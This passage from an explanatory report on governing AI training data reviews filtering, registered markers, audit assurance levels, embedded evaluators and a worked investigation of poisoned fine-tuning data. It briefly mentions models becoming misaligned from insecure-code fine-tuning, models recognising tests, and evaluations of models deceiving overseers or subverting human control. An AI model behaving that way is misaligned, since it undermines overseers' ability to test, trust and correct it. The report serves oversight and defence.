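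Their main example is marking out objects in pictures. UniLSeg, a model with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a standard test of this task, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. They also cite a 7-billion-parameter language model that outperformed the much stronger GPT-3.5 at answering questions after being fine-tuned for that task. These results show that size is a poor guide to narrow skills, but they are weaker evidence about long, varied tasks such as breaking into a company's network. The argument is stronger in biology, because a protein model can be far smaller than a leading chatbot, and its skill with viruses depends heavily on whether its developer included viral data.

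Gupta and colleagues use "data" to mean anything a model is exposed to, in training or in use. A model can retrieve a fact from these data or derive something new by combining harmless pieces, much as a person could use a physics textbook and a chemistry textbook to work out how to build a toy rocket. Existing laws restrict much of the material that would be harmful to retrieve, such as classified documents and child abuse images. Derivation is harder to regulate because each document the model combines may be permitted on its own.

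One proposal is to use a "fluency–correctness curve" to decide whether a model's size or its data matters more for a given task. It is based on the assumption that a model learns a task in two stages. The model first learns the form of a good answer, called fluency, and a larger model helps most at this stage. Once the model is fluent, better data help more than extra size. For example, if asked what Saturn's rings are made of, a very small model might produce broken phrases. A larger one would write a clear paragraph, but its accuracy would depend on what the model had learned about Saturn.

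An assessor would place a model on this curve for each risky task. The developer could then shrink the model or remove particular training data, depending on whether size or data was limiting performance. Gupta and colleagues say the method is still under development. They give no formula or measured curve, and they accept that fluency and correctness partly depend on each other. An assessor would probably have to train a series of models with different sizes and datasets to see whether size or data affected the score more.

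The later filtering experiments fit the two-stage idea, because removing specialised documents hurt larger models more than smaller ones. But the experiments did not include models as large as those of the leading companies, so they don't establish where on such a curve a leading model would fall.

### How the assumptions fare in 2026

Gupta and colleagues say that their work should be revisited if either of two assumptions fails. One is that powerful models cannot reason without having memorised information. Taken literally, this still holds, since developers train every leading model on enormous amounts of data. But the policy depends on the stronger assumption that withholding information from a model limits what it can do.

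Results from 2026 models have weakened that stronger claim. GPT-6 Astra can solve puzzle games whose rules it has to discover, and advanced models can complete much longer cyberattack tasks when given a larger token budget, with no change to their weights or training data. A curve based only on model size and data omits this effect. Extra computing helped much less on health questions, so withholding data probably still limits a model's factual knowledge more than its general problem-solving skill.

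The other assumption is that dataset distillation (shrinking a dataset while keeping what a model can learn from it) is still a distant prospect. Developers have since fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model. This shows that a small file can matter a great deal to someone who starts with a good model, but not that 1,000 examples could replace a whole corpus, because those models had already been pre-trained. The result supports the case for inspecting data, but such small datasets are also harder to find.

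The main practical objection is that regulators can estimate the number of operations in a training run before it begins, but may not know how potent a dataset is until someone has trained a model on it. A rule covering every small model trained on sensitive data could also burden thousands of harmless projects. Gupta and colleagues suggest ranking categories of risky information and labeling each dataset with the categories it contains, which would give a first estimate of what a model might learn from it. A regulator could then require tests of any model trained on a listed dataset, whatever the model's size. The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels could supply such a list for viruses. A university would have to test a small model trained on restricted viral data, while a company might not have to test a much larger model built to translate manuals. This seems the most workable version of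 the proposal, although it covers only hazards already on the list.

### Controls along the data supply chain

Hausenloy and colleagues see data governance as a way to fill gaps left by evaluations and by rules on computing power. Evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and developers usually run them after training. Once a data centre is built, overseers have no reliable way to monitor what its owner uses it for, and computing-power thresholds become too high as training gets more efficient. Data pass through many hands before training, so a government could act earlier and at several points. They recommend five measures.

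**Registered markers.** The author of a dangerous document would hide a random string in it and register the string with a regulator. The regulator would share the registered strings privately with developers, who would have to search their data for them and drop any document that contained one. Searching for exact strings takes much less computation than judging every document with a classifier. But a dishonest developer could delete the string and keep the document, and a later test of the model for that string would find nothing. A second marker that the regulator kept secret would help. The register would also need good security, because anyone who stole it could use it to find the dangerous documents.

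**Mandatory filtering.** Government safety agencies would define the harmful material, developers would remove it before training, and auditors would check the filters. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act as a partial precedent, although its data-quality rules cover high-risk systems and not the pre-training of general-purpose models. They expect some cooperation from developers because filtering can improve a model. Removing spam does, but a biosecurity filter also removes well-written scientific papers.

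**Dataset reporting** would require developers and data vendors to disclose their pre-training and fine-tuning datasets to a government auditor through a secure platform, along with each dataset's sources, filtering methods and any significant changes. The requirement would apply only above a spending threshold, to spare small companies, so it would exempt many of the small models that worry Gupta and colleagues.

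**Data security.** Developers would protect datasets, and the programs that generate synthetic data, as carefully as they protect model weights, using encryption, access controls and security audits. Someone who stole the pre-training data might be able to build a similar model. These measures would not stop people from extracting training text through a model's answers, and Hausenloy and colleagues find few established remedies for that problem.

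**Customer checks.** Vendors would verify the identity of anyone buying certain datasets, much as banks do with their customers, and report the buyers to the government. An investigator who found a dangerous model could then ask who had bought the relevant data.

The proposal's central difficulty, which its proposers admit, is that people can copy data at almost no cost and developers can increasingly generate it. This affects some of the five measures more than others.

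| Measure | After someone copies the data | When a model generates similar data |
|---|---|---|
| Registered markers | Still work if the copy keeps the marker | Fail, because new text has no marker |
| Mandatory filtering | Still works, because the filter judges content | Works if the developer filters generated data too |
| Dataset reporting | Works if the developer reports the copy | Works if the developer reports how it made the data |
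| Data security | Fails once a copy is public | Protects the generating program, but not against someone with another one |
| Customer checks | Fail once a buyer shares the data | Fail, because nobody needs to buy them |

Rules on developers' training data are more robust than attempts to keep data scarce. But they depend more on the developer's honesty, so the reporting and filtering rules need an auditor.

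On synthetic data, Hausenloy and colleagues reply that a model kept from acquiring a dangerous ability could not write data that teach it. The danger would then come mainly from models not covered by the rules, which is a reason for international coordination. This argument holds reasonably well for facts, such as the steps for growing a particular virus, but less well for behaviour, since a model can become misaligned by training on harmless-looking numbers that a misaligned model generated. It also offers no protection against capable models that people have already downloaded. The five measures could do a good deal to stop a careless developer from training on dangerous data, but they could only delay a determined person who already had the data.

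### Data rules backed by computing records

Singhal tries to deal with the same weakness by pairing oversight of data with oversight of computing use, which is harder to hide. Governments would decide in advance which data developers may accumulate and train on, and for what purposes. Records of computing use would reveal large training runs, and inspectors would then look for evidence of which data those runs used, through planted markers and membership tests on whole datasets. National authorities with licensing powers would deal with breaches.

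Suppose a government bans commercial training on a restricted collection of viral data. A cloud company's records show a large training run that a developer never declared, and the resulting model assigns an unusually high probability to a secret marker from the collection. Neither piece of evidence relies on what the developer reports. The records identify a model worth testing, and the marker connects it to the banned data.

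The scheme would miss small runs, however, including the one that Singhal uses to argue for it, the fine-tuning of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. If a model had 100 billion weights and each example had 500 tokens, one pass through such a dataset would take about

6 × (100 billion) × (6,000 × 500) = 1.8 × 10^18 operations

which is less than a five-millionth of the EU's threshold. No plausible system for recording large training runs would notice it. When customers fine-tune a model on its developer's servers, the developer can screen their data, and Hausenloy and colleagues also discuss restricting this kind of access. Nobody can do the same for a model that people run on their own machines.

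Singhal also proposes that developers state before training which sources they will combine, how people will rank the model's outputs, and what effects they expect. They would test combinations of data on a small system in a limited subject before moving to larger systems and broader subjects. This would connect decisions about data to tests while those decisions are still easy to change. But emergent misalignment hardly appeared in weaker models, so a small trial could have missed it. Singhal accepts that results from small systems will not always hold for larger ones.

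A defender of current practice could answer that developers' safety frameworks already assess deployment risks and assign responsibility for them. Singhal agrees that these frameworks are a reasonable place to start, but objects that the developer also chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. This is a strong argument for having someone else write the rules, though it leaves open how a government would specify permitted purposes for a model that people use for almost everything. Singhal doesn't claim to have shown whether current safeguards work, and treats that as a question for experiments.

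### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much confidence an audit should provide. Each successive level gives auditors deeper access and relies less on the company's own statements.

| Level | Length | Access concerning training data | Rough cost | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements about its training processes | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
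| AAL-2 | Months | Subsets of the data | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment; undeclared training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years | The data, with cryptographic records of training | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The data, with tamper-evident logs and inspection of hardware | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen |

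The cost estimates are very uncertain and cover the whole audit, which examines not only training data but also tests of the model, interviews with staff and records of decisions. At AAL-2, for example, an auditor might rerun some of the company's own evaluations, read the records of a release decision and ask the staff involved how they made it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. Auditors at most companies would therefore have only a statement about how training was done. Auditors at the leading companies would see a subset of the data. They could draw statistical conclusions about the rest if they picked that subset at random from the full dataset, but not if the developer chose it, so how the subset is chosen may matter more than its size.

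In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that outside evaluators "rarely — if ever" received training data. They acknowledge that deeper access can expose trade secrets, private information and material that matters to national security, but argue that companies already manage similar risks in mergers. There, a "clean team" reads confidential documents in an isolated setting and takes no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse inference from the refusal, as financial auditors can, which would give the company a reason to cooperate.

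### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators have gained deeper access since January. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk of misaligned AI agents inside the companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information, but the report does not list training data as part of it.

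In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish some commercially sensitive material, "like compute or training information", so it gives evaluators deep access to its information instead. This suggests that METR can learn much about how Anthropic trains its models. METR may still be unable to see all the training data, because information about training need not include the data itself and an ordinary employee may not have access to the whole corpus.

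The first results also showed a limit on what the public can learn from such access. In November, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid giving other developers information that could speed up their work. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's alone. METR was also allowed to disclose how far its findings depended on redacted material.

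OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their work covers model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, with access limited to an agreed scope. The team will examine, among other questions, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control.

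Apollo's question comes closest to data oversight. To answer it, the team would need to know which tasks OpenAI trains on and which answers it rewards, and might need to read some of those tasks and answers. The team would not need to see the web pages, books and code used in pre-training.

It remains unclear whether any of these evaluators can inspect a full training corpus. The announcements establish access to models, internal tests and some information about training, a real advance since January, but they don't establish a right to draw a random sample of the data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that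 no one forced OpenAI to invite them, but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge.

### The case for putting evaluation first

A sceptic could argue that the effort spent on seeing training data would be better spent on testing. Systems harm people through their behaviour, which tests measure directly. Reading the data only allows people to predict that behaviour, often poorly. Even specialists did not foresee what training on insecure code would do, and developers who filter out dangerous documents still have to test the model to find out whether the filter worked.

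Data oversight also takes money and skilled people from other work. Brundage and colleagues estimate a difference of about $400,000 between the most expensive AAL-1 audit and the cheapest AAL-2 audit. Only part of that would go to data oversight, but the full sum could pay for many more test runs, larger token budgets and a second team to check the first team's work. By contrast, an examiner could read random documents for years and still miss a few hundred poisoned ones.

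Each additional person with access to a corpus also increases the risk that medical records, trade secrets or dangerous papers will leak. A developer facing copyright lawsuits might accept a model evaluation within weeks but fight a request for its training data for years. Overseers who insist on both may get neither in time to affect a release.

Hardly anyone argues in full that oversight can rely on model evaluation without access to training data. Among researchers, Cen and Alur come closest, since they doubt that auditors usually need access to the whole training process. Goyal and colleagues add that deeper access to a model can bring diminishing returns, although they did not study access to training data. Google made a related argument about source code when lobbying in 2021. Developers also tend to favour model evaluation in practice, though inviting testers is not an argument against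 showing them data. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of skills such as cyberattacks, planning laboratory work and deceiving overseers.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally before release, and others depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Late test results are even less reliable when the model can recognise that it is being tested.

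This argument against testing only at the end is convincing, but it is less convincing as a case for data oversight, because an embedded team could test every checkpoint without inspecting the training data. The case against data oversight is weaker on data licensing, which no test can settle, and on claims that filtering made a model safe, which depend partly on the filtering records.

The disagreement narrows if developers keep data records that overseers read only when they have a specific reason. For each model, a developer could keep a provenance log and a fingerprint of each dataset, at modest cost and without showing the data to anyone. Overseers would examine these records only in response to a test result, a complaint or a claim about the data. A sceptic could accept most of this, because the expensive work would begin only when there was a specific reason for it. However, a fault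 that testing misses might never prompt an examination.

### One fault, from the test to the data and back

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate such a search with the case of a financial firm whose assistant, which runs on another company's model, promotes a fraudulent product. Their account ends with a diagnosis and a report. The steps below continue it through repair and retesting, and all the numbers are invented.

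**Finding the fault.** The firm sends the assistant 1,000 made-up client enquiries, and the assistant recommends the fraudulent product in 80 of them. Logs and document stores change quickly, so before changing anything the firm saves the logs, the instructions to the model, the records of its actions and a dated copy of the document store that the assistant consults. The developer saves the model's weights and fine-tuning data. In the original case, an outside regulator has only transcripts and a version label, and later learns that the developer has already updated the model. The regulator can no longer be sure that it is testing the model that did the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for a verifiable, timestamped record that links each output to the exact model and settings behind it.

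**Ruling out other causes.** The firm removes a suspicious entry about the product from the document store and repeats the test. The assistant still recommends the product 77 times, and chance could easily explain the difference from the earlier result. The firm's logs show that the checks on transactions ran as configured. The developer then puts the same enquiries to the version of the model from before its latest fine-tuning, which never recommends the product. The fault therefore probably came from the fine-tuning data.

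**Searching the data records.** A keyword search of the 50,000 fine-tuning examples finds 40 that name the product, and the provenance log traces all 40 to a single delivery of 2,000 examples from an outside vendor. An attribution method also gives high scores to other examples in that delivery, which praise the product's features without naming it. Such methods are too unreliable to be conclusive, but they give the developer a hypothesis to test.

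The developer returns to the model as it was before fine-tuning and repeats the fine-tuning three times with the same settings, removing different examples from the data each time.

| Examples removed | Fraudulent recommendations in 1,000 enquiries |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 80 |
| The 40 that name the product | 31 |
| The whole delivery of 2,000 | 0 |
| 2,000 chosen at random from other deliveries | 79 |

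A developer that deleted only the keyword matches would have left more than a third of the problem in place. The random deletion, a control, shows that removing an arbitrary 2,000 examples would not have helped. Together, these results are much stronger evidence about the cause than the attribution scores.

**Retesting.** If the model gives no bad answers to 1,000 enquiries, the true rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. For a firm that handles 100,000 enquiries a year, that still allows up to 300 bad recommendations. The developer therefore tests the model on 10,000 more enquiries, all newly written because the earlier ones guided the repair. If the model passes them all, the limit falls to about 30 a year for enquiries like those in the test. The developer also checks that the model still gives good ordinary advice, because the deleted delivery may have contained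 useful examples. Further questions cover other products, in case someone planted more than one. The developer then uses the provenance log to find any other models trained on the same delivery, which need the same test.

How confident each party can be in its conclusion depends on its access. In the original case, Dehghantanha and Homayoun assign high confidence to the developer's finding about the fine-tuning data, medium confidence to the firm's reconstruction from its logs, and low confidence to what the regulator could observe from outside. Before relying on the repair, the regulator would want to see the retraining results and repeat the final test itself. It would also want evidence that the developer trained the new model on the corrected data, such as an attestation that includes the dataset's hash. Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that nobody has yet tried their procedure on a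 range of real investigations.

The repair was practical because the fault came from fine-tuning. If the bad examples had been in the pre-training data, each comparison could have taken months on tens of thousands of chips. The developer would more likely have trained the behaviour away, blocked the product's name in the assistant's answers, and removed the suspect documents before building its next model. A retest could then show that the assistant had stopped recommending the product, but not that those documents had been the cause.
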